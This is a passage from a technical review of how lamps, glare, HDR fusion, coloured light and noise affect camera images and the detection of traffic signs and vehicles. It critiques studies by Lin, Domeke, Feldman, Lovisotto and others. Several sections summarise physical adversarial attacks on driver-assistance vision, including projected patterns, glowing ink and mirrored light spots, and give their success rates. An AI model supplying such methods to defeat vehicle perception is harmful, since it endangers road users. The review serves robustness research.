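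## Flashing lights that shine into the camera

A lamp that shines directly into the camera, such as an oncoming headlight or an ambulance beacon, can degrade the whole image, including signs the lamp doesn't light, whereas a lamp aimed at a sign mainly changes how that sign looks. *Image Quality Factors*, from the camera test equipment maker Image Engineering, calls a flickering source within the camera's view "illuminant flicker" and reports that such sources often cause faults in high-dynamic-range (HDR) images.

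There is less evidence about signs here than for strobes. The experiments with flashing light measured either picture quality or car detection, and the one study that ran sign detectors used steady sunlight.

### Flare, saturation and exposure hunting

When a light shines directly into the lens, some of it scatters off the glass surfaces, and off any scratches or dirt, and lands on parts of the sensor that should be recording other parts of the scene. This scattering, called lens flare, adds roughly the same amount of light to neighbouring dark and bright areas, which lowers the contrast between them. Light that falls evenly on the sign itself leaves the digits just as distinct, because it brightens the white face and the black digits in proportion.

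Suppose the white face of a sign sends 100 units of light to the sensor and the black digits send 10. The contrast, which is the difference divided by the sum, is 0.82. A lamp that doubles the light on the sign raises the values to 200 and 20, and the contrast is still 0.82. Flare that adds 100 units to both original values raises them to 200 and 110, and the contrast falls to 0.29. With 400 units of flare, it falls to 0.10.

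Saturation can remove the remaining contrast. Each light-sensitive element can record only up to a maximum amount of light. If that maximum were 400 units, the sensor would record the same value for the face (500) and the digits (410) in the last example, and no later processing could recover the digits.

A camera normally avoids saturation by reducing its exposure time or gain. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, considers a camera blinded once it can't reduce either any further. Petit and colleagues shone a laser at a Mobileye driver-assistance camera in a laboratory, and part of the checkerboard behind the laser disappeared from the picture. Blinding a camera takes more light in bright surroundings, because the camera has already adjusted to them.

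Sun glare is the best-studied case for signs. In *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) collected 2,157 images of American signs from dashboard-camera video with the sun in or near the view. They trained seven detectors on ordinary sign images, on glare images, or on both, and tested them all on glare images. The average mAP@0.5 was 0.35 after training on ordinary images, 0.59 after training on glare images and 0.68 after training on both.

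These figures compare training sets. They don't measure how much the glare itself worsened detection, because nobody photographed the same signs without it. The glare-trained detectors also had an advantage because they were trained on footage from the same cameras and roads as the test images. About half of the sign types appear in only one video, so some test frames came from the same drives as the training frames.

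After training on ordinary images, YOLOX scored 0.17 and YOLOv5 0.27, but the one-stage detector TOOD reached 0.57, close to the 0.64 it achieved after training on glare. The test images therefore still contained enough information to find many of the signs, but the YOLO models did not use it.

A flashing lamp should do less harm than a steady one of the same brightness, because the camera gets a clear view between flashes. Two automatic camera features can remove that advantage. One is exposure control, which lags a few frames behind changes in the light. Petit and colleagues note that headlights at night can make a camera reduce its exposure so much that signs, road edges and pedestrians in the background disappear.

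If a lamp makes the average picture four times as bright, the camera may cut its exposure to a quarter. A sign outside the lamp's reach then records a quarter of its usual light, and a pixel value of 200 on the 0 to 255 scale drops to about 107. When the lamp goes off, the exposure stays low for a few frames and the whole picture is too dark. The camera then raises the exposure again, and the next flash overexposes the picture. This cycle, called exposure hunting, happens only when the lamp flashes fairly slowly, because a lamp that flashes many times during each frame gives the exposure control an almost constant average.

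### Why HDR fusion needs steady light

The other feature is HDR fusion. A street at night has a wider range of brightness than one exposure can record, so the camera takes several exposures of different lengths and merges them. The short ones keep detail in bright areas such as headlights, and the long ones in shadows. One published sensor design uses exposures of 43 and 0.043 milliseconds, a ratio of a thousand to one.

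To merge the exposures, the camera has to put them on a common scale. A simple method divides each recorded value by its exposure time and takes a weighted average. If Iⱼ is the value that a pixel records in exposure j, Tⱼ the length of that exposure and wⱼ its weight, the estimated brightness is

Ê = Σ wⱼ (Iⱼ / Tⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

In steady light, a pixel that collects light for twice as long records twice as much, so every Iⱼ / Tⱼ gives the same brightness E, and it doesn't matter much how the camera sets the weights. A flash during exposure k breaks this rule. If the flash adds an average brightness P during that exposure, the estimate becomes

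Ê = E + P × wₖ / Σ wⱼ

If three exposures are weighted equally and a flash adds six times the scene's own brightness to one of them, the estimate is three times the scene's own brightness. This doesn't match the scene at any moment, with or without the flash.

A flash can make the finished picture darker. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this might happen. The camera may treat the inflated estimate as a very bright scene and compress the whole picture to fit, which pushes everything else towards black. Or the flash may saturate the long exposure, so that the camera discards it and has to build the shadows from short exposures that recorded almost nothing there. Some cameras skip the brightness estimate and blend the exposures directly, favouring whichever looks best at each pixel, and a flash changes which exposure that is.

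The flicker of ordinary LED lamps can cause milder versions of the same fault. Sumner (2020), in *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal*, models the error as a function of the timing between the lamp's cycle and the exposure, and the model also covers HDR with several exposures. According to AutoSens, earlier car sensors read out three or four exposures in succession, and the longer exposures handled flicker better but blurred moving objects more. Newer pixels can store more charge, so one long exposure covers a wider range of brightness. Sensors with several light-sensitive elements per pixel can record bright and dark detail at the same moment, which largely avoids the timing problem.

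### Eight cameras, several kinds of failure

Domeke and colleagues tried to cause this fault with a pulsed light. They tested seven cameras indoors and an eighth, the comma 3X, in a parked car. Each indoor camera recorded the same scene with no added light, steady light, randomly timed flashes and regular pulses. They matched the steady light to the pulsed light's measured brightness at the camera, so the comparison should separate the effect of timing from the effect of brightness.

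The table gives the share of frames under regular pulses that were much darker than the corresponding control frames. "Severe" means a loss of at least half the brightness, and "extreme" a loss of at least 80%.

| Camera | Severe, against steady light | Extreme, against steady light | Severe, against random flashes | Extreme, against random flashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
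| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 27.0% | 1.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cameras with zeros were still affected. The Kodak and the Raspberry Pi AI Camera produced much brighter pictures under pulses than under steady light. The onn camera's overall brightness barely changed, but the contrast between the test target and its background fell by 49%. On the iPhone, half of the frames went almost black while the median frame was more than three times as bright as under steady light, so the video must have swung between very dark and very bright frames.

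The disagreement between the cameras is unsurprising. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) lists the properties that determine how flicker looks in a recording, including the camera's exposure time, sensitivity, readout timing and HDR scheme, and the amount of charge a pixel can hold. A result from a phone or a security camera is therefore a poor guide to any particular car.

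The Wyze security camera gave the clearest result. It has a spotlight and infrared lamps that turn on when the camera detects too little light. They turned on in all 10 trials with regular pulses, but in none of the 10 with steady light or the 10 with random flashes. If timing made no difference, a 10-to-0 split between two sets of ten independent trials would occur by chance about once in 185,000 attempts. In the example that Domeke and colleagues show, steady light made the picture about six times brighter than with no lamp shining into the camera, whereas the pulses made it slightly darker.

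That is good evidence that timing matters on this camera, but weaker evidence that HDR fusion is responsible, because regular pulses could also disrupt the exposure control. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera had no HDR mode switched on and still lost at least half its brightness in more than a quarter of frames. Domeke and colleagues accept that strong light can disturb cameras without HDR, and base their argument on the extreme losses, which were most common on the iPhone and the Wyze. They compared different cameras, but running one camera with fusion on and then off would be a more direct test.

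Surrounding light greatly weakened the effect. In darkness, the pulses raised the iPhone's median brightness by about 60 units compared with no lamp. At 27 lux, about as bright as a dim room, they lowered it by 6 units, and at 239 lux by 5. In a simulation, some night scenes went almost completely dark, while daytime scenes changed by less than about 8% even in the conditions that most favoured the effect. Any problem for driving would therefore be mainly at night.

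### A speed-limit sign and a traffic cone

The eighth camera, the comma 3X, is the most like a car's own camera. It is a driver-assistance device that runs software called OpenPilot. Domeke and colleagues kept the car stationary, pointed the camera at a speed-limit sign, a traffic cone and a pedestrian, and placed the pulsed light where its effect would be strong.

Across 100 frames, the median brightness of the sign's area rose by 102%, and even in the darkest frame it was 21% above the reference. The contrast-to-noise ratio, which measures how well an object stands out from its background, rose by at least 44% in every frame. Yet Domeke and colleagues describe glare, lens flare and reduced visibility around the sign in their example images.

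Both can be true because the ratio is the difference in average brightness between the sign and its background, divided by the combined spread of brightness within the two areas. The digits add to that spread, so glare that washes them out makes the sign more uniform, which by itself raises the ratio. A sign with a higher ratio can therefore be easy to find but hard to read. Nobody ran a sign detector on the footage, so the effect on detection was not measured.

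The cone, which was in the same video as the sign, was severely darkened in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame its contrast-to-noise ratio fell by 91%. Most of the time its area was brighter than normal, like the sign's. The pulses could evidently darken only part of a picture. Other recordings from the device showed a dark horizontal band. A similar band that crossed the cone but missed the sign would explain the difference, though Domeke and colleagues don't identify the cause.

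OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under the pulses it also stopped showing either path. Domeke and colleagues recorded only the display and could not see the software's internal state. They write that their evaluation "does not establish failure of object detection, sensor fusion, planning, or vehicle control".

The indoor tests used a steady light as a control, but the car tests compared the flashing lamp only with the lamp switched off. A steady lamp shining into the camera at night would also cause glare and flare, and might also have made the path disappear. The car results therefore can't be attributed to the timing of the pulses or to HDR fusion.

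### Emergency lights and the detection of cars

Police cars and ambulances shine flashing lights into cameras every day. Between 2018 and 2021, Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on hit about 16 parked emergency vehicles. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the flashing lights could have contributed. The study concerns the detection of vehicles, not traffic signs. *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds* (Hope, 2024) reported on an earlier version of the work, which called the effect EpileptiCar.

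Feldman and colleagues fitted emergency lights to ordinary cars and filmed them with seven commercial driver-assistance cameras, including one in a Tesla Model 3. They then ran four widely used detectors on the footage: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Tesla footage contained a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three of the four it dropped below 0.4 at times. SSD's confidence was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in an extreme frame with them on.

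The timing of these swings links them to the lamp. Feldman and colleagues broke the confidence scores down by frequency and found a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second, which was absent when the lights were off. A light sensor pointed at the same lamp also showed a peak at that frequency.

The effect on detection differed between two sets of lights, each with seven flash patterns. The red-and-blue set pushed Faster R-CNN's confidence below 0.4 in 20% of frames. With the blue set, the same detector still found the car in about 90% of frames at a very strict confidence cut-off of 0.9. Colour probably doesn't explain the difference, because blue, yellow and red lights all disrupted the detector in a separate test. The two sets were different products and may have differed in brightness and flash patterns.

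Darkness made the swings in confidence wider, as in the pulsed-light experiments. With the lights flashing, the lowest confidence from Faster R-CNN was 0.59 in the dark and 0.95 in full sun. Slower shutter speeds also made the swings worse, which fits an explanation based on flare and saturation, since a longer exposure collects more of the lamp's light. Rolling-shutter bands on a strobe-lit sign show the opposite pattern, because a long exposure averages them away. Feldman and colleagues attribute the effect to flare, which changed the colours of the car in the picture. The camera's automatic exposure could also keep readjusting to a lamp that flashes 1.3 times a second, and most of their tests can't separate that effect from flare.

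Three standard trackers did not restore the lost confidence. At 24 frames a second, one cycle of the lamp lasts about 18 frames, so a dip can last much longer than the single missed frame that a tracker easily bridges. The published curves show confidence but not how long the tracker lost the car.

None of this establishes why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, and they note that investigators had already named driver distraction as a primary cause. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, the researchers don't know whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested, and most systems may already be resistant to flashing lights. But NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, told the team it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to emergency lights in some circumstances.

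A sign beside a flashing police car might be easier or harder to detect than the car itself. The sign is smaller, so flare could cover all of it, but its colours and shape are designed to stand out. The four detectors were trained on the COCO photographs, which have a stop-sign category, so the team could repeat the experiment with the same software and a stop sign in the scene.

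## Coloured light

In the tests with emergency lights, blue, yellow and red lamps all disrupted car detection, probably because they all cause flare. Colour matters more when a lamp lights the sign itself, because signs use red for prohibitions and blue for instructions, and a network trained on signs in ordinary light learns to rely on these colours.

The Tunghai group tested coloured light three times in 2025, using overlays, steady lamps and flickering lamps. The results disagree in places, partly because colouring an image is different from lighting a sign.

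### How a lamp changes the colours of a sign

The colour that a camera records depends on the light, the paint and the sensor. *Multi-color balance for color constancy* (2021) gives the standard formula for a matte surface:

P_c = ∫ E(λ) × S(λ) × R_c(λ) dλ

P_c is the pixel's value in channel c (red, green or blue), and λ is the wavelength of the light. E(λ) is the amount of light the lamp emits at that wavelength, S(λ) is the share of that light the paint reflects, and R_c(λ) is the sensor's sensitivity in that channel. The integral adds up the product of these three terms over the visible range.

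Because the formula multiplies the light by the paint's reflectance, paint can only reflect light that it receives. Red paint looks dark under a lamp that gives no red light, and black paint looks dark under any lamp. Glossy paint is an exception because a shiny surface also reflects some light like a mirror, in the lamp's own colour. Glossy black digits can therefore pick up a coloured sheen from certain angles. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) accounts for this reflection by adding a second term that leaves out S(λ).

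For most purposes a simpler version is enough. *Color Constancy by Reweighting Image Feature Maps* (2018) replaces the integral with one multiplication per channel, an approximation that goes back to von Kries:

P_c ≈ L_c × W_c

L_c is the lamp's strength in channel c, and W_c is the value the paint would have in white light. This version ignores differences within a channel. For example, a pure amber lamp and a mixture of red and green light can look identical on white paint, but red paint reflects the red part of the mixture much better than it reflects amber.

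The colour filters on a sensor also overlap, so a green lamp registers slightly in the red and blue channels. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) accounts for this with a three-by-three matrix at each point of the object instead of three separate multipliers, then adds a constant for the background light.

### What an overlay does instead

An overlay blends a colour into an image that the camera has already finished:

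new pixel = (1 − a) × image + a × colour

Here a is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid colour). This formula also adds a term, while the lamp formula only multiplies, so the two give very different results for dark paint.

A stop sign under blue light shows the difference. Suppose its white letters reflect 80% of all light, and its red face reflects 50% of red light but 5% of green and blue. The black digits of a speed-limit sign, added for comparison, reflect 3% of all light. The table gives the red, green and blue values in an image file, from 0 to 255, using the standard brightness curve with an exponent of 2.2. The blue lamp is idealised and registers only in the blue channel. In the fourth column, the lamp and white light each supply half of the blue light.

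| Paint | White light | Blue lamp alone | Blue lamp plus white light | Blue overlay, 50% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White letters | 230, 230, 230 | 0, 0, 230 | 168, 168, 230 | 115, 115, 243 |
| Red face | 186, 65, 65 | 0, 0, 65 | 136, 48, 65 | 93, 33, 160 |
| Black digits | 52, 52, 52 | 0, 0, 52 | 38, 38, 52 | 26, 26, 153 |

Under the blue lamp alone, the red face becomes almost as dark as black paint, but the letters still stand out sharply. Under a red lamp, the letters would have a red value of 230 and the face 186, so the word STOP would fade into its background.

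The overlay turns the black digits blue. Their blue value rises from 52 to 153, which corresponds to about a third of the light from a perfectly white surface. A real lamp would have to be eleven times as bright to raise black paint that far, and the white paint would saturate at a much lower brightness.

The overlay also reduces contrast. If two pixels in the original image have values x and y, their difference after blending is (1 − a) × (x − y), where a is the overlay's opacity. The overlay's colour cancels out, so at 50% opacity an overlay of any colour halves every difference in the picture. A coloured lamp, however, can remove the difference between two paints in one channel and leave it intact in another.

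An overlay is a better imitation of coloured lens flare, because both lighten dark areas. The Tunghai group describes its overlays both as light affecting the lens and as signs in different colours, but the formula suits only the first description.

### White balance and daylight

White balance is meant to remove colour casts from a camera's image. *CLCC* (2021) expresses it as three multipliers, L_g/L_r for the red channel, 1 for green and L_g/L_b for blue, where L_r, L_g and L_b describe the colour of the light. In the mixture of blue and white light in the table, blue is twice as strong as red or green, so the camera halves the blue channel. This makes the white letters neutral grey and returns the red face to its normal hue. Under the blue lamp alone, the red and green channels are empty, so no multiplier can restore them.

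The camera also needs an estimate of the colour of the light. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes the usual method, in which the camera derives this estimate from the captured image. This works when one kind of light fills the scene. If a coloured lamp lights only a sign, and the sign covers less than 2% of the picture, the estimate will reflect the colour of the street lighting and the sign will keep its colour cast. If the camera is so close that the sign fills the picture, the estimate may instead reflect the colour of the sign's paint.

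Even moderate colour casts can reduce accuracy. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, simulated wrong white balance on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects. Six well-known classifiers lost 10 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. All six are now old, so the size of the drop is mainly of historical interest. The simulated casts imitated errors between warm indoor light and bluish daylight, and were much milder than the cast from a single-coloured LED.

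Afifi and Brown also showed that random recolouring, a common way to vary training images, looks quite unlike a camera's white-balance errors. The camera applies further non-linear steps after white balance, and a simple change to the finished file, such as random recolouring or a uniform overlay, doesn't reproduce them.

Daylight dilutes a coloured lamp just as it dilutes a strobe. In the table, white light that matches the lamp in the blue channel is enough to make the face clearly red again. If the white light is ten times as strong as the lamp, the lamp raises the blue values in the file by only about 4%.

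A car's headlights add much less light. According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), international rules limit them to about 22 lux at the height of a sign 9 metres away. A clear sunrise or sunset gives about 400 lux. But the reflective sheeting on a sign sends headlight beams back towards the car, so the camera receives more reflected light from them than it would from the same amount of light hitting the sign from the side.

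### Forty-three signs under four overlays

*Simulated Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition of Autonomous Vehicles* (April 2025) reports the first Tunghai colour test. Lin and colleagues added a translucent red, blue, yellow or green overlay to GTSRB pictures and ran their YOLOv5 detector on them. They graded the 43 kinds of sign on the same scale as in the striped-overlay test, where "poor" means precision or recall below 0.5.

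| Overlay | Poor | Average | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 28 | 14 | 1 |
| Blue | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Yellow | 34 | 7 | 2 |
| Green | 17 | 25 | 1 |

Every colour did considerable damage. Yellow was the worst, though even yellow did less harm than the striped overlay.

Lin and colleagues write that every colour except blue affected recognition, but in this table 21 kinds of sign were recognised poorly under blue, more than under green. They also write that the detector failed to recognise blue signs under the blue overlay, which contradicts their claim.

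The lists of badly affected signs are also incomplete. One list names eleven signs with poor recall but gives no colour. Others name signs with poor precision: three under red, five under yellow, three under blue and one under yellow again. The second yellow list is presumably meant for green, which has no list. Even if all eleven signs in the first list were poor under every colour, the lists would account for at most 14 poor signs under red and 16 under yellow, while the table has 28 and 34. The table is probably more reliable, because each of its rows adds up to 43.

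The paper doesn't state the opacity of the overlays, and a slightly denser yellow sheet could make yellow light appear twice as harmful as green light. If all four overlays had the same opacity, each removed the same amount of contrast, and the gap between yellow and green must come from the shift in colour. A grey overlay would have shown how many signs became poor from the loss of contrast alone. Without one, the counts don't separate the loss of contrast from the shift in colour, and a lamp shining on a matte sign would cause only the shift in colour.

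### Three signs under coloured lamps

For the second test in *Simulated Attacks and Defenses Using Traffic Sign Recognition Machine Learning Models*, Lin, Yu and Chen (2025) taped signs to a white wall and lit them with real white, red, yellow, green or blue LEDs. They fed live video to YOLOv5, again trained on GTSRB, and ran the test with the room lights on and off. During each trial they moved the camera between 5 and 30 centimetres from the sign and kept only the highest-confidence result.

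The tables cover a stop sign, a 30 km/h sign and a blue "keep right" sign, so there are 30 combinations of sign, lamp and room lighting. Before retraining, the detector named the sign correctly in 19 of them: 11 of 15 with the room lights on and 8 of 15 with them off. It got the 30 km/h sign right all ten times, with confidence between 0.66 and 0.89. The results for the other two signs were much more mixed:

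| Lamp | Stop sign, room lights on | Stop sign, room lights off | Keep right, room lights on | Keep right, room lights off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | correct (0.25) | correct (0.52) | correct (0.30) | keep left (0.52) |
| Red | correct (0.81) | no entry (0.84) | road work (0.36) | road work (0.53) |
| Yellow | correct (0.74) | priority road (0.78) | priority road (0.76) | priority road (0.76) |
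| Green | correct (0.80) | turn right (0.56) | keep left (0.63) | correct (0.73) |
| Blue | roundabout (0.77) | roundabout (0.68) | correct (0.84) | correct (0.44) |

Some of these results fit the colour formula well. Black digits on a white disc keep their contrast under any lamp, which may be why the detector still recognised the 30 km/h sign. Under red light alone, the letters of the stop sign should fade into its face, and the detector misclassified it as "no entry", a red disc with a white bar. When the room lights were turned on, the detector classified the stop sign correctly again.

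The wrong answers also matched the colour of the lamp. All three errors under yellow light were "priority road", the only one of the 43 GTSRB signs with a yellow centre. Both errors under blue light were "roundabout", a blue sign. The three errors under red light were all signs containing red, but this is weaker evidence because most GTSRB signs have some red. The detector seems to have relied on colour even where the shape should have ruled the answer out, since a priority-road sign is a diamond and a stop sign is an octagon.

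The detector's failures on the blue sign are harder to interpret, because some happened without coloured light. Under the white lamp, the detector identified the sign correctly with a confidence of only 0.30 when the room lights were on, and classified it as "keep left" when they were off. Lin, Yu and Chen describe the detector's results on blue signs as unstable.

One possible cause is the training procedure. By default, YOLOv5 mirrors half of its training images, and a mirrored "keep right" sign looks like "keep left". If the group left this setting on, the detector would tend to confuse the two signs in any light. White balance is another possible cause, because a blue sign held close to the camera fills much of the picture.

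Distance had a large effect too. At 5 to 10 centimetres, coloured light did not affect the recognition of most signs. At 20 to 30 centimetres, the detector no longer identified most of the objects as traffic signs, except for simple designs such as speed limits. The detector may simply have been bad at finding signs that appear smaller, because it was trained on GTSRB's tight crops.

The table omits those misses because it keeps only the most confident result from each trial. It can omit correct results for the same reason. Lin, Yu and Chen report that contrasting light such as blue or green did not affect red signs at 5 centimetres, yet their tables give "roundabout" for the stop sign under the blue lamp. Both can be true if the detector was right at 5 centimetres and more confident in a wrong answer from further away. The 19 correct results therefore don't show the success rate per frame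 or how a tracker would have classified the sign from the whole video.

The experiment also included a condition without any LED light, but the published tables omit it. That control matters because the lowest confidence, 0.25, was for the stop sign under a white lamp with the room lights on, which should have been one of the easiest conditions. The group also didn't report the brightness of the lamps or the room. The score was better with the room lights on, as expected if the room light dilutes the LED light, but the improvement came entirely from the stop sign, which went from one correct result out of five to four.

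### The same speed-limit sign under flickering green light

The December 2025 paper *Comparison of Attacks on Traffic Sign Detection Models for Autonomous Vehicles* includes a green version of the flickering-LED test. Lin and Chen photographed a 30 km/h sign under white and green LEDs at four flash rates and ten shutter speeds. They report 40 photographs in total, but the percentages in their tables are consistent only with 40 for each colour.

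| Model | Correct under white light | Correct under green light |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| YOLOv5 | 26 of 40 (65%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |

The breakdown by flash rate confirms that YOLOv5 got only 3 of 40 photographs right under green light (7.5%): none of the ten at each of 30, 60 and 90 Hz, and three of ten at 120 Hz. The paper's conclusion gives its accuracy as 30%, but that is the classifier's figure, which Lin and Chen probably repeated by mistake.

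The difference between white and green light is much too large to attribute to chance. Dark bands across the sign aren't the only cause, because both lamps flickered at the same rates. At the slower shutter speeds, the classifier made no mistakes under white light but named the sign correctly in only 9 of the 20 photographs taken under green light.

Colour may still not be the whole cause. Lin and Chen did not report matching the brightness of the two lamps. They chose green because camera sensors are particularly sensitive to it, so the green channel may also have saturated in some of the longer exposures. If the phone's white balance compensated for the green cast, it would have amplified the nearly empty red and blue channels along with their noise. Photographs under steady white and steady green light of equal measured brightness would resolve much of this uncertainty.

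These results conflict with the September test, in which YOLOv5 recognised the same kind of sign under a green lamp with confidence of 0.82 and 0.85. The lamp in that test was steady and the camera was very close, but the difference in scoring probably matters at least as much. The September test counted a result as correct if the best frame was right, even if the detector failed in most frames, whereas the December test counted every photograph. The formula predicts that under green light the sign has a nearly black ring and black digits on a green disc. A person could read that sign, but a network that was not trained on green speed-limit signs might not.

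### Light patterns designed to mislead

Most other studies of light on signs use optimised patterns. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner et al., 2020) searched for images that, when projected onto a stop sign, would make networks miss or misread it. The team first projected 27 plain colours onto the sign to learn what the camera would record. As the colour formula predicts, the red face mostly produced different shades of red, while the white letters could also take on blue tones. A printed sticker can produce many more colours on the same surface than a projector can.

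The effect weakened as the surrounding light grew brighter. A classifier trained on GTSRB failed to recognise the stop sign in 99.96% of frames at 120 lux, 56.51% at 300 lux and 12.79% at 600 lux. The projector supplied almost nine tenths of the light on the sign at 120 lux and a little over half at 600 lux. A classifier trained on LISA, a set of American signs, was more vulnerable, failing in 69.05% of frames even at 600 lux. In a road test just before sunset, at about 120 lux, both classifiers failed throughout the approach, and the two detectors missed the sign in more than 77% of frames.

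Lovisotto and colleagues also tested each pattern on networks they hadn't designed it for. Those results come closest to showing what strong but untargeted coloured light does. At 120 lux, the pattern that hid the sign from the detector YOLOv3 in every frame never made the GTSRB classifier misclassify the sign. The pattern designed for the classifier hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 40.5% of frames at 120 lux, 2.0% at 300 lux and none at 600 lux.

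In one exception, the YOLOv3 pattern had no effect on the GTSRB classifier at 120 lux but caused misclassifications in 32.5% of frames at 600 lux. Dilution can't explain this increase. The team used a floodlight to reach the higher light levels, and its reflection on the sign may have contributed.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues found that the success of an attack with projected light depends as much on the surface as on the network. They made 64 attempts to give four household objects a chosen wrong label, and 31 succeeded. All 16 attempts on a cardigan worked, compared with 8 on a ball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Projected light can do little to change the recorded colour of very bright or shiny surfaces. The researchers also made a classifier read a metal stop sign as a speed limit sign outdoors, but did not report the light level in lux.

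According to their summary of the method, most classifiers cope with plain, uniform light from the projector. They mean a general rise in brightness, so this doesn't contradict the Tunghai results with strongly coloured lamps. Even a uniform colour can be part of an attack. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a study that varied the single colour of light cast over a whole displayed image.

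The colour formula doesn't hold for fluorescent ink, which absorbs light at one wavelength and emits it at a longer one, so a sign can glow in a colour that the lamp doesn't contain. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) applied optimised spots of transparent ink to signs and made the spots glow with ultraviolet light. They simulated each spot with the overlay formula above, which is easier to justify here because the ink adds its own colour.

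Yuan and colleagues then recorded real signs with a Tesla's camera and ran the video through separate models on a computer, so the following figures do not measure the Tesla's own sign recognition. YOLOv3 missed the treated sign in 91.59% of frames at 200 lux, 69.19% at 1,000 lux and 31.48% at 3,000 lux. Misreading was more persistent, with four classifiers still mislabelling the sign in 75% to 84% of frames at 3,000 lux. A later version of the study, *The Fluorescent Veil*, reports the same headline success rate of 98.31% in low light.

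Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, used white rather than coloured light. They searched for the position of a round bright spot that would make a classifier misread a sign, then reproduced the spot with mirrored sunlight by day and a flashlight at night. The classifier mislabelled all four real signs they tried on their campus in both conditions. The light changed how saturated red paint looked, but it changed black lettering so little that their software had trouble detecting where the light fell. *RFLA* (2023) also uses reflected sunlight, and optimises the colour and transparency of the shape as well.

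In simulation, Hsiao and colleagues fooled two GTSRB classifiers on 61% and 65% of "day" images and on 93% and 94% of "night" images, after 120 trial queries per image. The labels are misleading because the researchers sorted the images by brightness, and all GTSRB images come from daytime video, so the "night" images are dark daytime ones.

They argue that such spots could also arise by accident, such as from sunlight reflected off a building. That seems plausible, since 40 queries were enough to find a spot that caused an error in about half of the bright GTSRB images. But they chose the position of every spot by searching for errors, so their success rates don't show how often an accidental reflection would cause an error.

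The table compares the tests with real light. All the percentages and counts in the last column are failures of recognition.

| Study | Light on the object | Optimised | Surrounding light and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Yu and Chen | Steady coloured lamps and a white lamp | No | Room lights on: 4 of 15; off: 7 of 15 (no lux figures) |
| Lin and Chen | Flickering green lamp | No | Classifier 70%, YOLOv5 92.5% (no lux figure) |
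| Lovisotto and colleagues | Projected pattern | Yes | GTSRB classifier: 99.96% at 120 lux, 12.79% at 600 lux |
| Yuan and colleagues | Glowing ink | Yes | YOLOv3 missing the sign: 91.59% at 200 lux, 31.48% at 3,000 lux |
| Gnanasambandam and colleagues | Projected pattern | Yes | 31 of 64 attempts on household objects (no lux figure) |
| Hsiao and colleagues | White spots | Yes | 4 of 4 signs, by day and by night (no lux figures) |

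Both studies that measured the surrounding light found that the effect they tested weakened as that light got brighter. The same is probably true of the Tunghai lamps, but without lux figures it is unclear whether the green lamp would still affect detection at dusk, let alone at noon.

Two further studies from 2025 were entirely digital, so they have no surrounding light to report. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, added shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions to cropped signs from two datasets. Networks with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to shift, rotate or rescale the image before classifying it, were the most robust, especially to the lighting changes. *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences* optimises one shadow over a whole GTSRB sequence and changes its size as the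 sign gets closer. This is closer to what a camera in a moving car would record than a separate pattern for each image.

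## Gaussian noise

Random noise is the third disturbance in *Simulated Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition of Autonomous Vehicles*, an April 2025 paper from Tunghai, and the only one that doesn't simulate light from a lamp. Lin and colleagues added it to GTSRB images with a Python script. They report its variance, so readers can compare this part of the paper with other noise tests. They give no opacity for their striped and coloured overlays.

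### From variance to grey levels

Additive Gaussian noise gives every pixel a random error:

noisy value = clip(x + e), with e drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here x is the pixel's brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The error e comes from a bell curve centred on zero, with a separate draw for each pixel and colour channel. The standard deviation σ is the typical size of the error, and about two thirds of the errors are smaller than σ. The variance is σ². "Clip" means replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.

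The square root of the variance, multiplied by 255, gives the typical error on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file. A variance of 0.01 gives 0.1 × 255, or about 25 grey levels. Raising the variance fifteenfold, to 0.15, raises the typical error only about fourfold, to 99 grey levels.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the brightness divided by σ, so it is higher in the light parts of a picture than in the dark parts. Engineers often use the peak ratio instead, which compares the full brightness range with σ and equals 10 × log₁₀(1/σ²) decibels. The table gives both ratios, calculated before clipping, for the seven variances in the Tunghai test.

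| Variance | Typical error, in grey levels | Signal-to-noise ratio of a mid-grey pixel | Peak signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.5 | 5.0 | 20.0 dB |
| 0.03 | 44.2 | 2.9 | 15.2 dB |
| 0.05 | 57.0 | 2.2 | 13.0 dB |
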